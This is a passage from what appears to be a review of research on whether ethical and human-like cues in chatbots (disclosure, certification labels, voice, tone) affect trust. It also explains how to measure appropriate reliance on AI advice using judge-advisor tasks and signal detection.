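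Together, the five ratings explained 68% of the variance in trust (R² = 0.68), a high share for a study of attitudes. Hofeditz and colleagues concluded that applying fairness, transparency, security and accountability makes a chatbot seem more trustworthy.

### The missing comparison

The regression does not support that conclusion, because it pools the users of both chatbots and relates their opinions about ethics to their opinions about trust. A user of the neutral chatbot who assumed that it kept data safe and trusted it adds to the security coefficient just as much as a user who read the data protection notices. The coefficients could have been the same even if the cues had changed nobody's ratings.

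Because participants were randomly assigned, comparing average trust in the two chatbots would have been a direct test, but the paper does not report those averages. With 101 people, or about 50 per chatbot, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

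Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the chatbots differed in more than their cues. The researchers put the ethical chatbot on a website that imitated the official site of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, and put the neutral one on a page that looked informal and unofficial. The ethical chatbot also had a more official-sounding name. Users might well trust a national health agency more than an unknown website, whether or not its chatbot uses gender-neutral language. Hofeditz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend testing the cues without the websites.

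We also can't tell from the coefficients which cue worked. Transparency and accountability have separate coefficients but share a cue. After a few minutes of chatting, participants couldn't know whether either chatbot "prevents unauthorized access to data", so those who agreed with that item were probably relying on something else, such as the look of the page or their general impression of the chatbot.

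Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression of a person or thing influences judgements of its individual qualities. The order of the questions may have strengthened it, since participants said whether they trusted the organisation and the chatbot before they rated fairness or privacy.

A halo can produce a high R² by itself. If k predictors correlate at r with each other and with the outcome, then

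R² = k × r² ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If all six scores correlate with one another at r = 0.73, regressing one on the other five gives an R² of 0.68, the published figure. A general liking for the chatbot could therefore produce this R² by itself, even if no participant noticed any of the cues. But if this halo effect influenced every rating equally, the five standardised coefficients would also be equal, at about 0.19 each. The published coefficients range from −0.02 to 0.48, so either the halo effect influenced some ratings more than others or something else also influenced them.

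A larger experiment shows that a correlation between two ratings may not predict how a cue affects them. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 adults in the United States put 20 set questions to a simulated LLM, and in half of the conditions the researchers added a synthetic voice to the text. People who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, and this association was very strong (z = 23.35). The voice made the system seem more human-like but had no detectable effect on ratings of overall trustworthiness. The correlation alone would have suggested that adding a voice raises trust, an increase the experiment did not detect. Inferring a cue's effect from Hofeditz and colleagues' regression risks the same mistake.

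Their explanation of the autonomy result is even weaker. Because ratings of autonomy did not predict trust, they conclude that people are more likely to trust a chatbot with more dominant language, perhaps because citizens want clear guidance in a crisis. But neither chatbot was designed to be dominant, and a coefficient close to zero is not evidence for the opposite of what they expected. The figures in the table imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.1, which is compatible with a small effect in either direction.

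Hofeditz and colleagues presented all of this as preliminary and planned to collect more data. Their chatbots are a useful example of how to turn principles into cues, but the published analysis provides very little evidence that the cues raise trust.

### Telling customers that the seller is a machine

Telling users that an agent is a machine is a simpler cue to test, because it can be done in a single sentence. In *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which people ordered fast food from a working chatbot. The service was fictitious, and nearly all participants realised this. After ordering, participants rated their trust in the retailer, rather than the chatbot, from 1 to 7.

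In the first experiment, with 160 Europeans (average age 22), the chatbot greeted half of them with "I am here to guide you through your choice". For the other half, it added "I am a chatbot". The chatbot was otherwise identical for both groups and made no mistakes. Trust averaged 5.26 without the disclosure and 4.81 with it, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations.

The second experiment (231 people) also varied the chatbot's manner. One version was plain and formal, while the other used emojis, animated images, the customer's name and informal language. With the plain version, disclosure lowered trust from 5.35 to 4.23, a drop of 0.87 standard deviations. With the sociable version, trust did not differ significantly without disclosure (5.03) and with it (5.23).

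The third experiment (214 people) varied when participants learned they were talking to a chatbot. Some saw a page before the chat saying that they would talk to a chatbot supported by AI. Others learned it during the chat, from lines such as "I am a programmed textbot".

| Disclosure | Trust in the retailer | Intention to buy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 5.32 |
| On a page before the chat | 5.25 | 5.42 |
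| During the chat | 3.82 | 3.94 |

This is encouraging for companies that have to comply with the EU's disclosure rule, since an announcement before the chat satisfies it and did not hurt the retailer here. But the two disclosures also differed in wording and number. "Programmed textbot" sounds more primitive than "supported by artificial intelligence", and the chatbot reminded customers again when it thanked them for their order. Either difference could have contributed to the drop. Customers may also have paid less attention to a notice before the chat, although 96% of those shown it said they had noticed it.

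De Cicco and colleagues attribute the drop to speciesism, a belief that humans are superior to other beings, here extended to machines. Disclosure during the chat reduced trust only among people who scored high on a speciesism scale the researchers had adapted for chatbots. However, several of the scale's items measure more ordinary attitudes, such as whether people prefer dealing with humans or cannot stand automated service. People who dislike chatbots can be expected to react badly when a shop reminds them that they are talking to one, even if they don't believe humans are superior.

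The paper's claim that disclosure harms sales should also be treated with caution. In the first experiment, intention to buy was almost the same without disclosure (5.17) and with it (5.06). The researchers nevertheless report a negative indirect effect of about −0.13, which they get by multiplying the effect of disclosure on trust (−0.23) by the association between trust and intention to buy (0.59). Random assignment supports reading the first number as a causal effect, but the second is a correlation between two ratings by the same people, as in the Covid-19 study. The third experiment is better evidence because intention to buy itself fell with disclosure.

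PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which participants wrote longer replies to a chatbot introduced as a person called Sam than to one introduced as a chatbot. They also found the conversation with Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. A false introduction can therefore encourage people to confide in a system even if they don't quite believe it. This is a good reason to require chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots, whatever the effect on trust.

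It is less clear whether the lower ratings after disclosure were a mistake. De Cicco and colleagues describe them as discrimination against an agent that performed perfectly, which is fair if the agent is judged only on taking an order. But participants were judging whether the retailer keeps its promises and will not take advantage of customers. The retailer was made up and had no record of doing either, so no level of trust in it would be correct. The sociable version is also a concern because its emojis and animated images cancelled the effect of the disclosure, which was true and relevant, without giving customers any information about the retailer.

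### Labels and seals

Certification labels are the cue best supported by the signalling argument, because they can be harder for a bad system to obtain. Experiments have given mixed results on whether users respond to them. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others who were chosen to match the census. They found that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively. Interviewees liked the idea of labels and thought one could ease their worries, especially about privacy and data protection.

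*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants read about uses of AI with or without a "Trustworthy AI" label. The label raised cognitive trust (based on judged competence and reliability), affective trust (based on an emotional bond) and intention to use the system. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate had stronger effects than labels that did not, and the effects appeared at both high and low stakes.

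By contrast, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that trust seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that had issued the seal. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

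Who issues the label may explain much of the disagreement. A label conveys its issuer's judgement, so it should have little influence on people who do not know or respect the issuer. A sample with more confidence in certifiers would then show a larger average effect. De Almeida and colleagues recruited the 128 people in their first experiment through social media and direct messages. Of these, 68% lived in Germany, and most had a degree. They may have been more receptive to official-looking labels than the wider public, though the census-matched survey by Scharowski et al. also found labels effective. Wording could also matter, because if a label contains the word "trustworthy" and the questionnaire then asks whether the system is trustworthy, some participants will repeat what they have just read.

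Labels can also affect products that don't carry them. As the signalling argument predicts, De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less and were less inclined to use it. Whether the lower trust is appropriate depends on how many good systems lack a label, which participants couldn't know because the products were invented.

Labels that can show unfavorable information are more promising for calibrating trust than trust seals, which only give people a reason to trust a system more and whose absence is easy to overlook. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) studied labels about data security and privacy. Products without a label received an intermediate level of trust, which suggests that labels raised or lowered trust depending on the information in them. Nutrition labels on food work similarly, since unhealthy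 products must carry them too.

Wischnewski and colleagues also found that participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, but understood these seals least. Such a seal could raise trust among people who have only a vague idea of what was verified.

### Voices, typing and the word "I"

Some human-like features make a system seem well-meaning, although they are not ethical cues. In *Tricking into Trusting?*, Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 617 people that varied whether ChatGPT showed typing behaviour and whether it addressed users personally. Typing behaviour increased trust in the chatbot's benevolence, regardless of how inclined participants were to see human qualities in machines.

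Typing has nothing to do with a system's benevolence, so this gain was unwarranted. A study in the University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots* found that integrity mattered more than benevolence for trust in a chatbot. A cue that affects only perceived benevolence may therefore have little effect on overall trust. The study also found that people perceived personalised AI as more benevolent, competent and human.

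*Believing Anthropomorphism* examines the effect of a voice in more detail. Participants asked about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. After each reply, they rated its accuracy and the risk of relying on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere. Those who heard a voice as well as seeing the text rated the answers as more accurate, even though the wording was identical. The voice had no general effect on perceived risk or on the intention to check.

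The same experiment varied whether each reply began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", which had no overall effect. With "I", participants rated medication answers as more accurate and less risky, but career answers as less accurate and more risky. The researchers suggest that "I" may sound like an expert when the topic is medication and like a personal opinion when it is careers, but they call this speculative. With three kinds of rating and five topics, a few such differences could also appear by chance, so the result needs repeating before designers rely on it.

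A cue may also suit some tasks better than others. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports three experiments that tested this, with 113, 153 and 179 participants. In the first, people watched two versions of a chatbot and chose one. The human-like version greeted them, said "I" and used emoticons and emotional expressions. When the chatbot gave advice on mental health, 37 of 59 people (63%) chose the human-like version. When it controlled lights and heating, 16 of 54 (30%) did.

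In the second experiment, participants said what they would need from a partner in various tasks. They wanted a partner with more capacity for feeling when discussing mental health or moral responsibility than when coding or looking up information (4.14 against 3.36 out of 7). They wanted about the same capacity for planning and acting in both kinds of task (6.13 and 6.14).

Only the third experiment measured trust. Students worked on all four kinds of task with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). It used about four times as much emotional wording in the mental health and moral discussions as in the coding and search tasks, and students attributed more feeling to it in those discussions. They nevertheless trusted it slightly less, by 0.16 points. Hüholt varied the task but did not manipulate ChatGPT's wording, so this result does not show that emotional language lowers trust. The students may have had more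 confidence in a language model for programming than for moral questions. The first experiment varied the wording but recorded which chatbot people preferred, and people can prefer a friendly chatbot without trusting it more.

*My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend* (Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann, 2025) describes another case in which human-like design did not foster trust. Results probably vary partly because researchers measure different things. Typing affected ratings of benevolence, and a voice affected ratings of the accuracy of single answers but not of overall trustworthiness, which was measured with a single question. A rating of the whole system combines many impressions, so a weak cue can change one of them without noticeably changing the rating. The cues also differed in how much attention they attracted. A voice accompanies every word of a reply, whereas the researchers suspect that participants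 skipped the opening phrase with "I" after seeing it several times.

### Tone and moral advice

Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix (2025), in *Increased morality through social communication or decision situation worsens the acceptance*, found that perceived morality and trust do not always rise together, although they should if ethical cues work as Hofeditz and colleagues suppose. In their experiment, 317 people in Germany received recommendations from a robot on video, in decisions that were not moral, somewhat moral or very moral. The robot spoke either functionally or socially. In the social style, it talked about itself, included more intimate content and used phrases with "we".

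Participants saw the sociable robot as more human and more moral than the functional one, but not as more trustworthy, likeable or intelligent. They followed the two robots' recommendations about equally often. In a further analysis, the more moral the robot seemed, the less often people followed it, which the researchers had not expected. The kind of decision mattered more than the robot's style. In moral situations, people saw the robot as more moral but trusted it less and followed it less often.

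These results count against a simple halo effect, in which people who see a robot as more moral also rate it as more trustworthy and intelligent. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that a robot that talks about itself and says "we" seems to have its own point of view, and people may not want that from a machine advising them on a moral choice.

Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes an experiment in which Zhang and Zhao varied both a chatbot's tone and the moral content of its answers. They recruited 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and well educated. Each spent about six minutes and twenty turns talking to a chatbot about personal stress. One version was warm, with expressions of care and emojis, and the other was formal and efficient. Participants then read a moral dilemma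 in which the worst outcome was either death or some lesser harm. The chatbot gave a prewritten answer that either accepted harm to one person to prevent greater harm or refused to cause harm.

Tone alone had little influence on how moral the chatbot seemed. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at stake, they attributed more moral emotion and a greater ability to choose responsibly to the formal chatbot, especially if it had recommended sacrificing one person to save many. Participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to a chatbot that recommended this sacrifice than to one that refused. Zhang suggests that they took the recommendation as concern for saving lives.

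Differences in stakes may help reconcile some of the other findings. A sociable manner protected trust in the pizza chatbot, where little can go wrong, but had no benefit for the robot in the German experiment, which gave advice on moral decisions. The two experiments also differed in country, medium and the object of trust, so this comparison is only suggestive. It would be reasonable to test a warm tone in the benefits chatbot separately for simple questions about deadlines and for questions about losing a home.

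Dolan quotes Zhang as saying that the aim should be to help people trust AI "more wisely", not to make them trust it more. The experiment could not measure whether people's trust was wiser. People find a chatbot's advice more acceptable when its tone matches the seriousness of a dilemma, but a company can match the tone whether the advice is good or bad.

### Higher ratings and deserved trust

In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately kept the quality of the system the same. Both Covid-19 chatbots drew on the same ministry website, the pizza chatbot took orders without faults in every condition, and the answers with and without a voice were identical. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a cue, but it also means that the system deserved the same trust for its performance in each condition. If the ratings changed, the experiment cannot show whether they moved towards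 the right level or away from it.

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are right, and users who see no cue expect 65% to be right. A cue that raises their expectation to 78% makes their estimate more accurate. If users expected 80% to begin with, the same 13-point increase would leave them overconfident. In both cases, trust ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 might rise from 4.2 to 4.9.

Researchers can learn more by also varying the system, as Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust requires. In a hypothetical experiment, one version of the benefits chatbot deletes residents' questions and another keeps them. Residents rate their trust in the city's handling of their data from 1 to 7.

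| Privacy cue | Version that deletes questions | Version that keeps them | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| "We delete your questions" on both | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Notice that states the actual storage setting | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

A researcher who looked only at average trust would recommend the second option, in which the city deceives half of its users. The third option leaves average trust unchanged but is the only one that helps residents tell the two versions apart. An experiment that tested only the version that deletes questions would find no difference between the second and third options, because that version scores 4.8 under both.

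At least one experiment on labels varied the quality of the system. The software vendor OwnYourAI summarises it in *Certified But Imperfect*. The 644 participants used an AI to identify bacterial infestations, and the system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable. Before using it, people trusted the certified system more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and the certificate no longer directly affected trust. An unreliable system also disappointed people more if it had been certified, which lowered their trust.

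If the summary is accurate, the certificate mattered most before people had their own evidence about the system. This is a good reason to measure trust before and after use, rather than only with a questionnaire at the end of a session. But participants could discover the system's errors by using it, so the result may not extend to a privacy notice, which residents cannot check by using the chatbot.

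## Scoring reliance on right and wrong advice

Researchers usually use a judge-advisor task to observe what people do with a chatbot's answers, which trust ratings don't show. The format comes from research on advice between people. The participant, or judge, answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers again. With the benefits chatbot, residents might decide whether a claimant must report a lodger, read the chatbot's answer, and then keep or change their decision. The researchers know the right answer and can compare it with the first decision, the chatbot's answer, and the final decision.

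*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Without that first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the chatbot changed a resident's mind or agreed with what she already thought.

### Measures that leave out the right answer

Three common measures describe how much people follow advice:

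- Agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers
- Switch rate = answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from it
- Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice applies to numerical answers. If a resident guesses that her monthly payment will be €400, the chatbot says €500 and she settles on €450, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. People overshoot the advice in about 6% of cases, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, and researchers commonly reset the resulting weights above 1 to 1.

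*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that the average weight is typically about 0.3. The same average can come from very different behaviour. Ten residents who each move 30% of the way towards the advice have the same average as seven who ignore it and three who adopt it completely.

Descriptions of the advisor also affect the weight people give to advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. An ethical cue also describes the advisor, so it could raise the weight even if the advice is no better.

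None of these measures distinguishes good reliance from bad, because none of their formulas includes the right answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this for agreement in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Suppose an AI gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a user follows seven, for an agreement rate of 70%. All ten of her decisions are right if she follows the seven right recommendations, but only four are right if she follows the three wrong ones and four of the right ones.

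The switch rate has the same problem. Two residents might each disagree with the chatbot on 60 questions, with the chatbot right on 40 and the resident right on 20. The first resident switches to the chatbot's answer on 30 of the 40 questions it got right. The second switches on 10 of those 40 and on all 20 that the chatbot got wrong. Both have a switch rate of 50%, but the first ends with 50 right answers and the second with 10.

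### Errors corrected and right answers kept

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses the user's first answer to separate these cases. When the user and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, there are four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
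| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They summarise the outcomes in two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = own errors corrected after right advice ÷ all own errors that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance = own right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all own right answers that met wrong advice

Both range from 0 to 1, and a user who always recognised which advice was right would score 1 on both.

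The ratios leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. If a resident and the chatbot both say yes and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the chatbot or her own judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also defines reliance only where the two differ, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule. An older approach counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the user had already made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis found each approach in ten of their 22 studies.

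Leaving out cases of agreement makes the ratios easier to interpret, but it can miss a harm. According to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A resident who would otherwise have checked a wrong date might not do so if the chatbot confirmed it, and neither ratio would record this effect.

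Readers comparing studies also need to check the denominators. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as a share of all initial disagreements, whereas one minus relative self-reliance is a share of only the initial disagreements where the advice was wrong. Suppose a user initially disagrees with wrong advice 20 times and with right advice 40 times, and gives in to the wrong advice 4 times. Her over-reliance is 7% (4 of 60) by the first definition and 20% (4 of 20) by the second. Raees and Papangelis's appendix also inverts the fraction for the weight of advice and gives a formula for relative self-reliance that always equals 1, so researchers should not copy either formula.

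Schemmer and colleagues tried out their ratios by having 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw an AI's verdict, and half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words the verdict was based on. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right half the time.

| | Own errors corrected | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
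| Advice with explanation | 38.9% | 69.5% |

The rise in corrections was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in kept answers was not significant (p = 0.54). Average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

Schemmer and colleagues infer from the 71.9% that people without explanations were largely able to recognise wrong advice. But the two ratios are informative only when read together, and the other one contradicts this inference. Keeping 71.9% of right answers means switching to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and the same people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time. They changed their minds about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, so their high self-reliance looks more like stubbornness than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

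### A cue that helps and harms

Suppose a city adds an audit badge to its chatbot and then studies 60 disagreements between the chatbot and residents. The chatbot is again right in 40 and the resident in 20. These figures are invented.

| | Without badge | With badge |
|---|---|---|
| Own errors corrected, out of 40 | 20 (50%) | 32 (80%) |
| Own right answers kept, out of 20 | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
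| Right final answers, out of 60 | 36 | 40 |
| Cases of under-reliance | 20 | 8 |
| Cases of over-reliance | 4 | 12 |

With the badge, four more answers are correct, but over-reliance triples. The badge would therefore look like a success if only accuracy were reported and a failure if only over-reliance were.

The gain also depends on how often the chatbot is right when people disagree with it. If the numbers were swapped, so that it was right in 20 cases and wrong in 40, and the percentages stayed the same, residents would correct 10 errors and keep 32 right answers without the badge, for a total of 42. With the badge, they would correct 16 and keep 16, for a total of 32, so the same effect on behaviour would now leave them with ten fewer right answers.

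In general, if the chatbot is right in R disagreements and wrong in W, the badge changes the number of right answers by 0.3 × R − 0.4 × W. The badge helps only if R is more than one and a third times W. The result therefore depends partly on how often the experimenter makes the advice wrong. In the hotel review experiment, the AI was right half the time, so a cue that made people follow its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, would have looked worse than it would with an AI that is usually right.

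Even when accuracy rises, some errors may be worse than others. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a person who would have been wrong anyway and one who gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice. The badge prevents 12 errors of the first sort and causes 8 of the second. The city should remove the badge if it considers causing an error more than one and a half times as bad as failing to prevent one.

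*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the same pattern in real data. Explanations with examples led people to correct a larger share of errors but keep a smaller share of right answers.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people tell right advice from wrong, from bias, which is their readiness to accept advice of either kind. The badge might have changed either one. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate both from the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. The hit rate H is the share of right advice that people accept, which is the same as relative AI reliance. The false alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice they accept, or one minus relative self-reliance.

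- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84. A d′ of zero means people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The value of c is positive when people tend to reject advice and negative when they tend to accept it.

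Without the badge, H is 0.5 and F is 0.2, so d′ is 0.84 and c is 0.42. With the badge, H is 0.8 and F is 0.6, so d′ falls to 0.59 and c to −0.55. Residents went from reluctant to compliant and became somewhat worse at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy rose only because the chatbot was right in most of the disagreements.

For the averages in the hotel review experiment, the formulas give a d′ of about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them. People could barely tell right advice from wrong without explanations, and the explanations may have helped a little.

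Berger and colleagues examined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take any. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, many people would have done better by accepting more advice indiscriminately. A persuasive but uninformative cue would therefore probably improve accuracy on tasks like these, and designers testing it could easily mistake that for better judgement.

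Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the danger with two hypothetical interventions that both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% when the AI is right 70% of the time. With the first, people follow 30% of recommendations instead of 50%, and all the ones they follow are right. With the second, they follow 90%, and all the ones they reject are right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in an experiment. Accuracy was similar across designs, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding, and expertise did not prevent this.

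Sensitivity also depends on whether people can recognise the errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which don't. If a chatbot's mistakes about deadlines were random and residents had nothing to check them against, residents would be most accurate if they always followed the chatbot when it was right more often than they were overall, and never followed it otherwise. Unlike a badge, a link to the rule gives them something to check the answer against.

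The formulas assume that the impressions people form of right and wrong advice vary equally widely. They also fail if someone accepts all or none of the advice, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually add half a case to each count to avoid this, which has little effect on the scores with hundreds of cases but a considerable effect with ten.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used signal detection to test whether a warning helps people cope with a faulty AI. The 131 German-speaking participants either sorted geometric forms into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They did this alone, then in a later session with advice from a mock AI rather than a chatbot. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in stages to 45%, and then recovered.

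Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the AI generally performed well but might make errors, and that they should use it. They told the other group that human intuition is useful for spotting such errors, and asked them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The sceptical instruction did not help. Here d′ measures how well people sorted the images, rather than the advice. With the AI's support, d′ rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the other, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. According to the paper's abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but the data better fit the description in its discussion of no change with a slight tendency to worsen. The clearest difference was that sceptical participants gained a little less from right advice. They may also have lost a little less from wrong advice, but that difference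 could be zero.

The effect on switch rates is even smaller. When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, both groups adopted it about 74% of the time if it was right and about 35% of the time if it was wrong. Applying the formulas for advice gives a d′ of about 1.06 for the sceptical group and 1.04 for the other. Some of these switches may not be reliance, because people who were guessing could have changed their answers in the later session without any advice.

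The paper reports contradictory findings about trust. According to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse. According to the results, discussion and conclusion, trust fell and distrust rose, but the signs of the printed regression coefficients match the abstract. The data are public, so a reanalysis could resolve the contradiction. Until then, the study isn't usable as evidence for either direction.

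Peters and Scharlau think their finding casts doubt on the disclaimers that chatbots display before a conversation. That is reasonable as a warning, but the contrast they tested was weak because both groups heard that the AI could make mistakes, and only at the start.

### Crossing the cue with real quality

A test of an ethical cue should independently vary whether the cue is present and whether the quality it refers to is good or bad. The key result is the interaction, which is the cue's effect when the quality is good minus its effect when the quality is bad. In the earlier example, the badge raised acceptance of right advice by 30 percentage points and of wrong advice by 40. The interaction is −10 points, so the badge made people less selective about which advice they accepted, even though accuracy rose.

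In signal detection terms, the change in d′ (here 0.59 − 0.84 = −0.25) is the interaction on the z scale, and the change in c reflects the general shift towards accepting advice. The interaction's sign can depend on the scale. A cue that raised acceptance of right advice from 90% to 96% and of wrong advice from 40% to 50% would have a negative interaction in percentage points but a positive one on the z scale. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the data.

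*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is a good model of how to report such a test. Adding explanations to an AI's advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper also tested whether the explanations affected right and wrong advice differently and found no significant difference (p = 0.404 and 0.387). When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

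A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no interaction, because interactions are hard to detect. If each participant sees only one of the four combinations, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. For an effect of half a standard deviation, that means roughly 500 people instead of 130. Researchers need fewer people if they show each participant both right and wrong advice. That is easy with deadlines but harder with a privacy policy, which normally applies to the whole conversation.

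### Cues that are not about accuracy

Comparing reliance on right and wrong advice is appropriate when the cue concerns accuracy, such as an admission of uncertainty or a link to a source. Many ethical cues concern other qualities, so researchers need to vary those qualities instead and count a behaviour other than following advice.

| Cue | Quality to vary | Behaviour to count |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice | Whether the city deletes questions | Disclosing personal details |
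| Statement of equal service in Polish | Whether answers in Polish are as accurate as in German | Polish speakers acting on an answer without checking it |
| Route for complaints | Whether staff read and act on reports | Reporting a mistake there instead of going to the counter |
| Request for consent | Whether the chatbot waits for the reply | Leaving a form with the chatbot unsent |

A privacy notice works well if it leads people to disclose more to systems that protect their data but not to systems that don't. The earlier comparison of a chatbot that deletes questions with one that keeps them could therefore measure disclosures instead of trust ratings. If the same reassuring notice raised the share of residents who mention a lodger from 30% to 50% on both versions, the interaction between notice and version would be zero, and the notice would have led more residents to give information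 to a system that stores it. A notice that accurately states whether questions are deleted should raise disclosure only where the city deletes them. Counting accepted deadlines would miss both the harm and the benefit.

Such an experiment needs information that people would mind losing but should not expose them. The researchers could record that a participant pressed "send" and discard the text before it reached any server. They would also have to explain afterwards which version each person had used.

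Other conversations have no agreed standard to score against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If a resident asks whether she should ask her brother for money, a researcher can record whether she follows the chatbot's suggestion but can't classify doing so as over-reliance. Factual replies can also be hard to score. An LLM may give the right deadline and the wrong form in the same reply, and a resident may accept only one of them. Raees and Papangelis note that most existing measures assume a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting, and that researchers have hardly explored alternatives for generative AI. Researchers can divide a reply into separate claims and score each one, but this works only for claims that someone can verify.

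## Experiments on what cues do to reliance

Researchers have tested several kinds of cue on LLM chatbots that are sometimes wrong. Most of them made people either more willing or less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Links to sources have the best record of helping people resist wrong answers while still accepting right ones, but people often don't open them.

### Wording that admits uncertainty

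A few words of doubt can greatly affect whether people accept an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on a model's answers to trivia questions when different phrases came before them. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, people chose between taking the model's answer and looking it up themselves.

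| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be a difference of four people. People seem to have treated "I would answer it's" as a fairly confident answer, although the phrase expresses no particular confidence.

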